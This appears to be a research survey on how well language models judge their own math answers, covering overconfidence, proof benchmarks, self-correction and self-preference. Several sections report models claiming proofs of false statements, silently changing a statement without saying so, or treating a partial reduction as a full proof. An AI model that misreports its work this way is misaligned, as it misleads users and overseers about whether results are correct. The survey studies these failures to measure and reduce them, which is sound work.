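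A model's measured overconfidence can depend greatly on how it is asked to express its confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a model that wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it had the option of abstaining, and 80% when it gave a number, because it tended to choose 5, the number for "certain", whatever the case.

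Token probabilities are sometimes closer to a model's accuracy than its stated confidence is, but not always. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 60 to 78 points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by token probabilities. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence for GPT-4o and two Llama models. These models reasoned before answering. Once the working ends with "the answer should be C", the next token is almost certain to be C, whether or not C is right, so its probability mostly shows that the model will repeat its own conclusion.

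Stated confidences can also be inconsistent with one another. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models give a separate confidence for each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be right, so the four numbers should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 135% to 315%, depending on the method and on whether the chat format attributed the answer to the user or the model.

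### From school problems to competitions

*DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) measured the stated confidence of small open models on three sets of word problems: GSM8K, the simpler SVAMP, and GSM-Hard, which puts much larger numbers into GSM8K problems. It reports calibration error rather than average confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Average confidence is at most accuracy plus calibration error, and it reaches this limit if the model is overconfident in every group. The last column of the table gives this upper limit.

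| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SVAMP | 77.8% | 19.2 points | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 75.8% | 21.5 points | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 35.2% | 59.5 points | 94.7% |
| Mistral-7B | SVAMP | 66.5% | 32.1 points | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 52.6% | 45.1 points | 97.7% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM-Hard | 18.5% | 76.8 points | 95.3% |

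The true averages were probably close to these limits. A model that always states 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its error rate, which for Mistral on GSM-Hard was 0.815. Mistral's actual score was 0.766, and the other five scores were also slightly below the corresponding error rates. Both models therefore seem to have stated very high confidence on every set, even though Mistral got more than four out of five GSM-Hard problems wrong.

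Confidence also responds weakly to difficulty on competition problems. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which measures confidence by either a stated score or the probability of the generated text, Llama 3.1 8B got none of the 2025 AIME problems right, so its calibration error of 64.5 points equals its average confidence. On MATH, it got 21.4% right with a calibration error of 48.1 points, so its average confidence was at most 69.5%. Its accuracy was therefore 21 points lower on AIME than on MATH, but its average confidence was at most 5 points lower.

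#### How certain does the working sound?

Reasoning models write long solutions that can sound more or less certain, even when nobody asks for a percentage. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate how decisive the wording of each step was, from 0 to 1. On short texts, Gemini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.88. The table compares average decisiveness with accuracy on 933 AIME problems and 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields.

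| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | AIME | 62.8% | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Humanity's Last Exam | 6.3% | 0.68 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME | 86.9% | 0.75 |
| QwQ-32B | Humanity's Last Exam | 11.2% | 0.55 |

QwQ's accuracy was 76 points lower on the expert questions than on AIME, but its decisiveness was only 0.21 lower. On AIME, its wording was less decisive than its accuracy justified. However, decisiveness is not a probability of being right, and averaging it over all the steps can hide a tentative start followed by a firm conclusion.

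The model's internal confidence was fairly high, as its firm wording suggested. Gani and colleagues estimated internal confidence from token probabilities, from the model's activations, and from how often it wrote a consistent step when it tried again. For DeepSeek-R1-8B on Humanity's Last Exam, the three estimates averaged between 0.65 and 0.73, although 94% of its answers were wrong. These estimates apply to single steps, and a solution can be wrong even if most of its steps are likely.

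### Too confident on hard questions, too cautious on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, none of them a math benchmark. Average confidence was 88%, while average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did much better, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

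Those question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built a test in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, then predicts the age at death and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Actuarial tables supply the correct probability. Average confidence was too high for the 1-year range (34.2%, compared with a correct probability of 9.6%) and too low for the 20-year range (80.5%, compared with 92.0%).

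Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes too little with difficulty. For example, a model that states 80% confidence in every answer is 40 points overconfident on a problem set where it gets 40% right, and 15 points underconfident on one where it gets 95% right.

People show the effect too, according to experiments going back to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977). Michael and colleagues cite these experiments but did not test any people themselves. Because the people and models answered different questions, the similar pattern doesn't show which of them is more overconfident.

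On the lifespan test, reasoning models' confidence matched their accuracy much more closely. They averaged 53.5% confidence and a 54.2% score, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed as the questions got harder, so its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for each point of added difficulty. The reasoning models were also mostly newer and larger than the chat models, so their training in reasoning may not be the only cause of their better calibration. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also found reasoning models better calibrated on tests that need a lot of reasoning, but their advantage was less consistent on factual questions.

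The best models now solve nearly all competition problems, so their confidence can greatly exceed their accuracy only on harder problems, mostly in research mathematics.

### One hundred conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures, half little known and half moderately well known, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. All were in geometric analysis, the field of several of the researchers. On August 12, 2026, the model estimated its chance of proving or disproving each one. It then worked on them until September 1, with access to the literature, computing tools and parallel copies of itself.

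The researchers removed 13 of the 100 problems. Eight had already been solved, two by the model while it was preparing the list and six in published work. Three did not pose a clear true-or-false question. In the last two, the model's answer depended on a condition having been left out of the question, so it did not settle the original question.

For the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%. If the forecasts had been accurate, it would have solved about 54. It solved 9, or 10.3%, and a computer checked the results in Lean. (Some of the Lean proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain.)

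| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The model was overconfident in every band. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. According to Khaitan and colleagues, it repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. The conjecture it rated at 90%, about minimal hypersurfaces, reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

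The study's design probably made the overestimate larger, because the model listed only problems that it rated at 50% or more. Selecting by an unreliable estimate favours problems where the estimate is too high. The model's forecasts for problems it rated below 50% might have been more accurate, but the study did not collect any. On the other hand, the forecasts were for one or two sessions, and the model had almost three weeks.

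These forecasts also differ from confidence in a finished answer, because the model made them before it had a solution to judge. For 75 of the 87 conjectures, the model made partial progress and the campaign claimed no solution. Other people solved three of the other 12 after the forecasts. The model greatly overestimated what it could solve, but that did not lead to dozens of false claims.

#### Useful rankings from bad probabilities

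The forecasts were still useful for choosing which problems to try first. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more (23.5%), and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%).

AUROC measures this ability to rank. There are 702 ways to pair one of the 9 solved problems with one of the 78 unsolved ones, and AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the solved problem had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. The result was 71.4%. Random forecasts would average 50%, and a perfect ranking would score 100%.

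Calibration and ranking are separate because AUROC, which measures ranking, depends only on the order of the forecasts. Dividing every forecast by six would lower the average to 10.3% and cut the calibration error from 51 points to about 6 without changing their order. But nobody could have known in advance to divide by six, and the right divisor may differ for another field or model.

The evidence that stated confidence ranks problems well is weaker than the evidence that it is too high. Only nine problems were solved, so the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.9. A random order would put at least four of the nine in the top 17 about 7% of the time. The nine successes also weren't all independent, because one argument solved two of the problems and another solved three.

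On school problems, small models' stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well. In Xu and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral, barely better than chance, and 0.71 for Qwen. Qwen's confidence ranked its answers about as well as ChatGPT's did on the conjectures, and its calibration error was less than half as large.

### Do models admit that they have failed?

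When a model attempts a proof, its most important statement of confidence is often whether it claims to have one at all. In the Open Proof Corpus, a 2025 collection of competition proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 wrong solutions. The model admitted that it could not solve the problem in only 114 of them, or less than 7%. OpenAI's o3 wrote 109 of these, but even o3 gave a wrong proof more often than it admitted failure.

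MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark tests this directly by asking models to try to prove false statements. Since August 2026, it has used claims that recent papers refute, such as disproved conjectures. Any claimed proof must therefore be wrong, so a language model can classify the response without checking the mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues score each response from 0 to 3.

| Points | Response |
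|---|---|
| 0 | Claims to have proved the false statement |
| 1 | Proves a different statement without acknowledging the change |
| 2 | Acknowledges changing the statement, admits that the proof is incomplete, or says it cannot find one |
| 3 | Identifies the statement as false |

If the changed statement still contradicts the paper's result, the response gets at most 1 point.

An earlier question about the game Lights Out shows how the scale works. In the game, pressing a bulb switches it and its neighbours on or off. The false statement said that pressing every bulb is the only way to turn all the lights off if and only if each bulb has an even number of neighbours and the network has an odd number of perfect matchings (ways to divide all the bulbs into neighbouring pairs). Four bulbs in a ring are a counterexample, because pressing all four is the only solution but there are two ways to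 pair them up, an even number. In four attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed a proof once, corrected the statement without saying so twice and recognized the mistake once. On the current scale, that would earn 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 points out of 12, or 42%.

#### Scoring below a model that always gives up

A model that always said it could not find a proof would get 2 points out of 3 every time, or 66.7%. Several strong models score lower. The table gives the October 2026 results, along with scores on ArXivMath, MathArena's set of research questions with a final answer.

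| Model | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3% | 49.7% |

Gemini 4 Argon answered more research questions correctly than Opus 5.5 but scored about half as much on the false statements, averaging 1.19 points out of 3. With an average that low, at least 40% of its responses must have earned 0 or 1. No open model has beaten the 66.7% baseline either.

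A model may "prove" a false statement partly because the prompt tells it to try to prove the statement. To test this, Dekoninck and colleagues gave three models true and false statements from the March edition and asked whether each was true. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly classified 81.3% of the true statements but only 60.7% of the false ones, and the other two models also did worse on the false ones. The models tended to accept plausible statements even when the prompt allowed them to disagree.

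#### What the newest models admit

GPT-6 Astra gave no false proofs in its 168 responses to the August statement. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and wrote in the other 91 that it could not prove it. It also labeled all 13 of its wrong final answers on ArXivMath as guesses, though this is less useful to a user if it labels many of its right answers the same way.

Dekoninck and colleagues report the same behaviour for GPT-6.1 Sol in August, but the counts are for Astra. Astra earned 77 × 3 + 91 × 2 = 413 of a possible 504 points, or 81.9%, while Sol scored 86.3%. GPT-5.4 came first on an early leaderboard for the benchmark with 37%, under a different scoring scale.

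A model could also avoid false claims by never claiming to have proved anything. To check for this, the researchers gave Sol 53 true statements from the September edition as well as the false ones, with two attempts at each.

| | Claims a full proof | Admits an incomplete proof | Rejects the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 70 | 34 | 2 |
| False statements | 2 | 49 | 55 |

Sol claimed a proof for 66% of the true statements and 2% of the false ones, so it was not simply giving up. It admitted failure on about a third of the true statements. When it claimed a proof, the statement was true in 70 of 72 cases, though the test did not measure whether those 70 proofs were valid. All four of its errors about whether a statement was true came from one question, where it relied on a 1996 theorem that the new paper had shown to be false.

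## Why is a model easier on its own answer than on another's?

A model may approve its own wrong answer because the chat marks the answer as the model's own, or because the misunderstanding that produced the mistake also affects the check. Hiding who wrote the answer can remove the first cause but not the second.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) includes a problem about counting the ways to seat five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent around a circular table, with the members of each party together and rotations ignored. The three groups can go around the table in 2 ways, and each party of five can sit in 5! = 120 orders, so the answer is 2 × 120 × 120 = 28,800. The wrong solution halves both 120s and gets 7,200. If a model rejects this solution when a user supplies it but approves it as its own, the attribution must be the cause, because the mathematics is the same. A model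 that counts only 60 orders for five people will approve 7,200 whoever wrote it.

### The same answer under two labels

To test the effect of the label, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put an answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. The six open models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 70 billion parameters. The main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, but they also used GSM8K. The table shows how much average confidence and calibration error rose, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

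| Way of asking | Confidence, MMLU | Calibration error, MMLU | Confidence, GSM8K | Calibration error, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | +15.8 | +9.8 | +19.5 | +14.2 |
| Percentage | +18.1 | +17.9 | +10.1 | +8.0 |
| Phrase | +26.8 | +26.1 | +13.5 | +13.9 |

On MMLU, the researchers put each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time. The models were more confident in an option placed there than in the same option supplied by the user, even though three of the four were wrong and most were not what the model would have chosen. Models often agree with users, but that tendency would have had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on MMLU, with increases of 8 to 22 points.

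When asking for a percentage or a phrase, the researchers also wrote "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer" in the other. This slight difference in wording may account for some of the increase, and the position in the chat for the rest.

The effect on math varied widely between models. On GSM8K, the label raised the probability of "True" by 36 points for the smaller Qwen3 model and 37 points for Llama 3.1 70B. For the larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, five of the six increases were about 3 points or less, although both models showed large increases on MMLU. They probably solve nearly all GSM8K problems and are close to full confidence under either label, which leaves little room for an increase.

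#### Presenting the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest a simple remedy that requires no retraining. They copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. On MMLU, this cut the average calibration error from 61 to 43 points when the model gave its confidence as a percentage, and from 50 to 24 when it used a phrase.

MMLU makes the remedy look better than it is. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong by design, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. A model that gave every option 25% would have had a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19. With the remedy, the models' average Brier scores were 0.18 for phrases, 0.21 for the probability of "True" and 0.35 for percentages. Only the phrases did better than giving 25% every time, and the difference was small. The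 GSM8K results are better evidence for the remedy, because the models judged a single answer to each problem and calibration still improved.

The models also gave their confidence without reasoning first. A model that works through the problem before judging the answer may depend less on the label.

### Errors in the model's own output

Tsui measured whether models correct errors, rather than how confident they are. He tested fourteen open models without reasoning training, putting the same error either in the model's unfinished reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model answered. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer despite the error.

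| Error | In the model's output | In the user's message | In the model's output, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial mistakes, such as 1 + 1 = 3 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| Mistakes that GPT-4.1 added to GSM8K solutions | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Real model mistakes on harder problems | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the relative difference between the first two columns the "blind spot". For the GSM8K solutions it is 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. The average over all models and problem sets was 64.5%, which means that the models' success rate was 64.5% lower when the error was in their own output, not that they missed 64.5% of errors.

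Claude Sonnet 4 also had a blind spot, though a smaller one. It reached the right answer on 97.4% of the GSM8K problems when the error was in the user's message and on 65.5% when it was in its own output.

This test is closer to checking during solving than to self-verification, because nobody asked the models for a verdict. The two conditions also differ in more than the label. A solution that already ends with an answer looks finished, so a model continuing it may stop there. A user's message requires a new reply, which gives the model a chance to comment on the error. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the author's role from that of the position in the conversation.

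The effect of "Wait" suggests that stopping too early explains much of the blind spot. When Tsui added this word after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, even though the error was still in the model's own output. "But" and "However" helped less. Every solution in the test was wrong, so the test didn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. That risk is real, since the models in Huang and colleagues' 2023 tests lost accuracy when they reviewed their own solutions.

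The role still has some effect of its own. In each of two models, Tsui calculated the average difference between the activations at the end of an error in the user's message and at the end of one in the model's own answer. He then shifted the activations for the model's own errors by that difference, to make them more like those for a user's. This raised the share of GSM8K errors that Llama 3.1 8B corrected from 1.9% to 25.8%, and a stronger shift raised it to as much as 31.4%. Shifts of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect. The model corrected 65.2% of the errors when they really were in the user's message, so the shift closed less than half the gap. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

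#### Reasoning models

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot for their own errors. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 91.6% of the GSM8K problems right when the error was in its own output and 88.9% when the error was in the user's message.

Tsui attributes this to the training examples. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical examples in two large sets of reasoning data contain 30 and 170. To test this, he trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, nearly all of them on subjects other than math. Its success rate at correcting GSM8K errors in its own output rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, and its blind spot fell from 97% to 35%. Part of that fall came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors, from 65.2% to 55.6%. Without that drop, the blind spot would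 have been 44%.

#### The model's real mistakes

In the experiments so far, the model had not made the errors in its "own" output. Tsui also took real mistakes by three small models and showed them to the same models as a user's work. The table compares these mistakes with the GSM8K errors for two of the models. The real mistakes come from ProcessBench, excluding its olympiad-level problems.

| Model | Added error, in the model's output | Added error, in the user's message | Model's real mistake, in the user's message |
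|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 65.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0% | 89.5% | 12.5% |

Moving an added error to the user's message raised the success rate by 63 percentage points for Llama and 70 for Qwen. But when mistakes the models had really made were presented as a user's, the models corrected only about one in eight.

The last column covers only 105 problems for Llama and 64 for Qwen, all of which the model had already failed to solve. The low rates may therefore reflect a lack of ability as well as a specific misunderstanding. The cause makes little difference to a user who wants a model to check itself, because all of the model's wrong answers come from problems it failed to solve.

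### Why solving the problem again is a weak check

Another way to check an answer is to have the model solve the problem again without seeing its first solution, and approve the answer if the two answers match. This removes the label, but it works well only if a second attempt rarely repeats the first mistake.

Suppose that after a wrong first answer, the second attempt is also wrong 70% of the time, and that half of those second failures give the same wrong answer. Solving again then approves

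0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35,

or 35% of the errors. In the hundred-problem example from the first section, where the model got 80 right and 20 wrong, 14 of the 20 would go wrong again and 7 would produce a match.

With the same figures, the check would reject an average of 6 right answers. The model solves 6 of the 20 problems it first got wrong on its second attempt, and since the order of the attempts is arbitrary, on average 6 other problems will go from right to wrong. The check then approves 74 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so its precision is 74/81, or about 91%, which is better than the 85% from the model's own verdicts in that example. But if the two attempts were unrelated, the second would fail on only 20% of the first attempt's errors instead of 70%, and the check would approve 2 wrong answers instead of 7.

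The overestimate would be only 1 point, because the 6 right answers that the check rejects nearly offset the 7 wrong ones it approves.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows how a model can repeat a mistake even when its attempts are sampled randomly. Small models made rough numerical estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. For each question, the researchers calculated a model's average error and how far each attempt was from that average. These deviations were almost uncorrelated between attempts, as expected from separate random samples, but the average error was the same across attempts. Averaging more attempts therefore reduces only the random part of the error. For example, if a model tends to overestimate a quantity by a factor of ten, averaging a hundred estimates will give a very steady answer that is ten times too large.

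### Do reasoning models repeat their mistakes more often?

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers match. He used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their parameters. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. For each problem with at least two wrong answers, he calculated the collision rate, which is the probability that two of the wrong answers, picked at random, are the same. If *n* answers are wrong and *nₐ* of them give the particular answer *a*, the rate is

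the sum over all wrong answers *a* of *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1).

For example, if three of five wrong answers to the seating problem are 7,200 and the other two are 14,400, the rate is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4.

| Problems | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (a sample of 500 from MATH) | Qwen3-8B | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 0.297 | 0.487 |
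| AIME | Qwen3-8B | 0.141 | 0.263 |
| AIME | Qwen3-32B | 0.096 | 0.193 |

The rate also rose for both models on a third set of competition problems and on two multiple-choice tests. With reasoning on, about half of all pairs of wrong answers on MATH-500 matched, as in the worked example. If Qwen3-8B's second attempt failed 70% of the time in both modes, checking answers by solving the problems again would approve 27% of its errors with reasoning off and 36% with it on.

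A model makes fewer mistakes with reasoning on, and the problems it still gets wrong may be ones that lead to a particular wrong answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave at least two wrong answers on 117 problems with reasoning off but on only 25 with it on. To allow for this, Althoubi compared the modes on only the problems with at least two wrong answers in both. The rate still rose with reasoning on, from 0.374 to 0.457 for the smaller model and from 0.297 to 0.453 for the larger.

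These two comparisons use 21 and 19 problems, and the margin of error for each includes no change. The rate rose in all nine matched comparisons that had enough problems to count, which is stronger evidence, but those nine involve only two models from one family.

Mistakes in the answer key could also raise the rate. If the key is wrong, a good model will give the same correct answer every time, and the scoring program will count each one as the same error. With only about 20 problems in a comparison, a few bad keys would matter. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, but removing them made little difference to the errors that models shared.

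#### What this does to majority votes

Matching wrong answers can outvote the right one, so a higher collision rate should make majority voting less useful. But the models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, which left fewer difficult cases to decide by vote. Althoubi found that fewer than half of the attempts were right on 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on, averaged across the five tests. On MATH-500, the share of such problems fell from 11.4% to 3.4% for the smaller model.

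The two effects roughly cancelled. Voting raised Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it on. The first increase is three times as large, but voting removed a little under a third of the errors in both modes. Across four reasoning models and four others, it removed an average of about a quarter of the errors in each group.

When most of a reasoning model's attempts were wrong but at least one was right, voting picked the right answer 9.8% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the other models. This fits a higher collision rate, although the difference could be chance. With reasoning on, agreement between attempts was also a slightly worse guide to whether an answer was right. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the smaller model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the larger.

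Althoubi tried seven ways of giving confident answers more weight in a vote, with eight models on five tests. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

### Other models share some of the same mistakes

A different model is less likely to repeat a mistake, but its errors aren't fully independent of the first model's. In the study of numerical estimates, the errors of two attempts by the same model correlated at about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for attempts by two different models. A few questions with enormous answers may inflate both figures.

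*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, choosing at random among the three wrong options would have made them match a third of the time. They matched substantially more often than that, and two closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Models agreed on more of their errors when they shared a developer or architecture, and also when both were accurate. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs, but it covered only small models and a different kind of question.

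Shared errors of this kind fit Lu and colleagues' results from the second section, where checkers approved more wrong answers when the solution resembled their own. The checkers weren't told who had written an answer, so ownership labels can't explain that result.

### How much is self-preference?

Even without a label, a model might recognize its own writing style and favor it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating several earlier experiments with an added control. In the math experiment, a model compared a right answer to a MATH-500 problem with its own wrong answer. The researchers measured the probability that it would vote for its own answer, then replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem and measured the probability again.

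The 11 models voted for their own wrong answers with an average probability of about 39%, compared with about 37% for wrong answers from another model. Only about 2 points of the 39 therefore depended on who wrote the answer. Seven of the models were no more likely to vote for their own wrong answers than for another model's.

Two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, favored their own answers by 12 and 20 points. Both differences were statistically significant, but they are based on only 24 and 20 problems because these models made few mistakes. Qwen models also favored their own answers on MMLU, where self-preference was more common than on math. Having the models reason step by step before voting did not reliably reduce self-preference.

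Roytburg and colleagues also limited the comparison to cases where the other model had given the same wrong answer. The results were similar, though less precise. This comparison is the best evidence that recognizing their own writing had little effect on most of the models, because the problem and the final answer were the same and only the author differed.

However, the results don't show that a specific shared mistake was responsible. In the main comparison, the judges voted for the other model's wrong answer almost as often as for their own, even though the two answers didn't have to match. A model that can't solve a problem may be a poor judge of any answer to it. This would make the model look lenient towards itself, since its own wrong answers are always to problems it couldn't solve.

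Gonzalez and colleagues found a negligible same-family effect for university proofs, which also gives little support to self-preference. Their prompt called every proof a "student solution", so the test covers any effect of a model recognizing its own style, but not the effect of telling it who wrote the proof.

### Which experiments can separate the causes?

An experiment can separate ownership from shared error only if it changes one of them at a time.

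| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| The answer appears as the model's or the user's | The text | An effect of the ownership label |
| The model or another model wrote the solution | The problem, the wrong final answer and the label | A preference for the model's own writing |
| The model's wrong answer or a different wrong answer from another model | The problem and the label | A shared mistake, a preference for its own writing, or both |
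| The model solves the problem again | The problem and the model | How often mistakes repeat |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the first comparison, although their wording also changed slightly. Roytburg and colleagues made the second and third. The earlier comparisons of models grading their own and others' proofs are harder to interpret because the proofs differ in quality and in how easy their errors are to see.

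None of these studies varied both the author and the label on the same set of math problems. To do so, researchers could collect problems that two reasoning models had both answered wrongly, some with the same answer and some with different ones. Each model would then judge both solutions twice, once labeled as its own work and once as a user's. A model would approve more of the solutions labeled as its own, whoever wrote them, if the label mattered, and more of the answers that matched its own, whatever the label, if shared mistakes mattered. The test would also need correct answers, because otherwise a label that made a model reject more of everything would look like an improvement.

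## Can a model detect an error and still approve the answer?

When a model approves a wrong answer, its internal state may contain no sign of the error, or it may contain one that doesn't affect the verdict. A model that hasn't detected the error needs more ability or an outside checker, but one that has detected it may need only a little training, or a tool that reads the sign directly from its internal state.

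### Reading a model and changing it

A language model processes text in layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes activations for every token and passes them to the next layer.

A probe, like those in the third section, is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. If a probe trained to detect errors works on new solutions, the activations contain information that correlates with errors. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, because the probe is a separate program that researchers trained with their own labels.

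Interventions such as activation patching can show what the model uses to reach its verdict. If copying one component's activations from another run changes the verdict, that component can affect it. However, the copied activations may put the model in a state that no real text would produce.

### A sum with a matching mistake

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) used both methods on four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Every problem required adding two single-digit numbers. For example, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution calculates 5 + 8 = 13 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples. The model must say whether this reasoning is valid. The researchers made wrong versions by changing the 13 to another number, such as 16, in the calculation, the conclusion or both.

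| Model | Sum says 16, conclusion says 13 | Sum says 13, conclusion says 16 | Both say 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

A model scored only if it rejected the wrong version and approved the correct one, so random guessing would score 25% and approving everything would score 0%. When both numbers were wrong, three of the four models did worse than guessing, even though all four predicted the correct result of every sum.

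The explanation involves attention heads, which let one token draw on information from earlier tokens. Bertolazzi and colleagues found heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the number in the conclusion with the number in the sum. Qwen2.5-1.5B processes numbers one digit at a time. If the number is 16 in the sum and 13 in the conclusion, one of these heads links the two 1s strongly but not the 6 and the 3. If both numbers are 16, the head links both pairs of digits. It does the same when both are 13, the correct answer, so its attention pattern doesn't show that 16 is wrong.

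To test whether these heads affect the verdict, the researchers gave the model a solution with 16 in both places. They replaced the attention patterns of six heads with those from a solution where only the sum was wrong. The model then caught many more of the matching errors. This shows that the heads can control the verdict. It doesn't show how much they normally affect it, because the researchers also made the copied patterns about three times stronger.

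A probe could read the correct result, 13, from Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations only in the higher layers, but the model compares the digits in the middle layers. Information passes upwards through the layers, so the comparison can't use a result that is computed later.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then took activations from layer 22 of the model's 28 layers and added them to layer 1. Accuracy on the matching errors rose by about 81 points and fell only slightly on solutions where only the sum was wrong. This is strong evidence that the model had the information it needed and that this information could have been used in the verdict. The same change helped Llama much less.

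Timing may not explain all the differences between models. Phi-3-Mini caught the most matching errors, and its middle layers already held some information about the correct sum, which fits the timing explanation. But Qwen2.5-Math caught the fewest, even though its middle layers also held some of this information.

These models had to give their verdict immediately. A model that reasons first can write "5 + 8 = 13" itself, and the 13 then passes through every layer as part of the text, so reasoning should make this failure less common. Models that reason may still rely on matching numbers, since the much larger judges in the second section also accepted wrong answers more often when the working contained the same wrong value.

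### Fifty-one problems and a flawed test

*Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?*, a 2026 study, tested whether a base model is better at recognizing valid solutions than at producing them. If it were, it could help train itself without an outside teacher. The study used 51 AIME competition problems that the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts at each. The researchers preregistered the test, fixing the method and the rule for judging the result before they ran it. The model failed on every criterion, so they followed that rule and cancelled a larger run with a 7-billion-parameter model.

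Researchers made 17 measurements on models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model read a correct or a corrupted solution, and they measured the probability it gave to a fixed final answer. The probabilities barely differed between correct and corrupted solutions. The researchers took this as a sign that models of this type in general can't tell good reasoning from bad.

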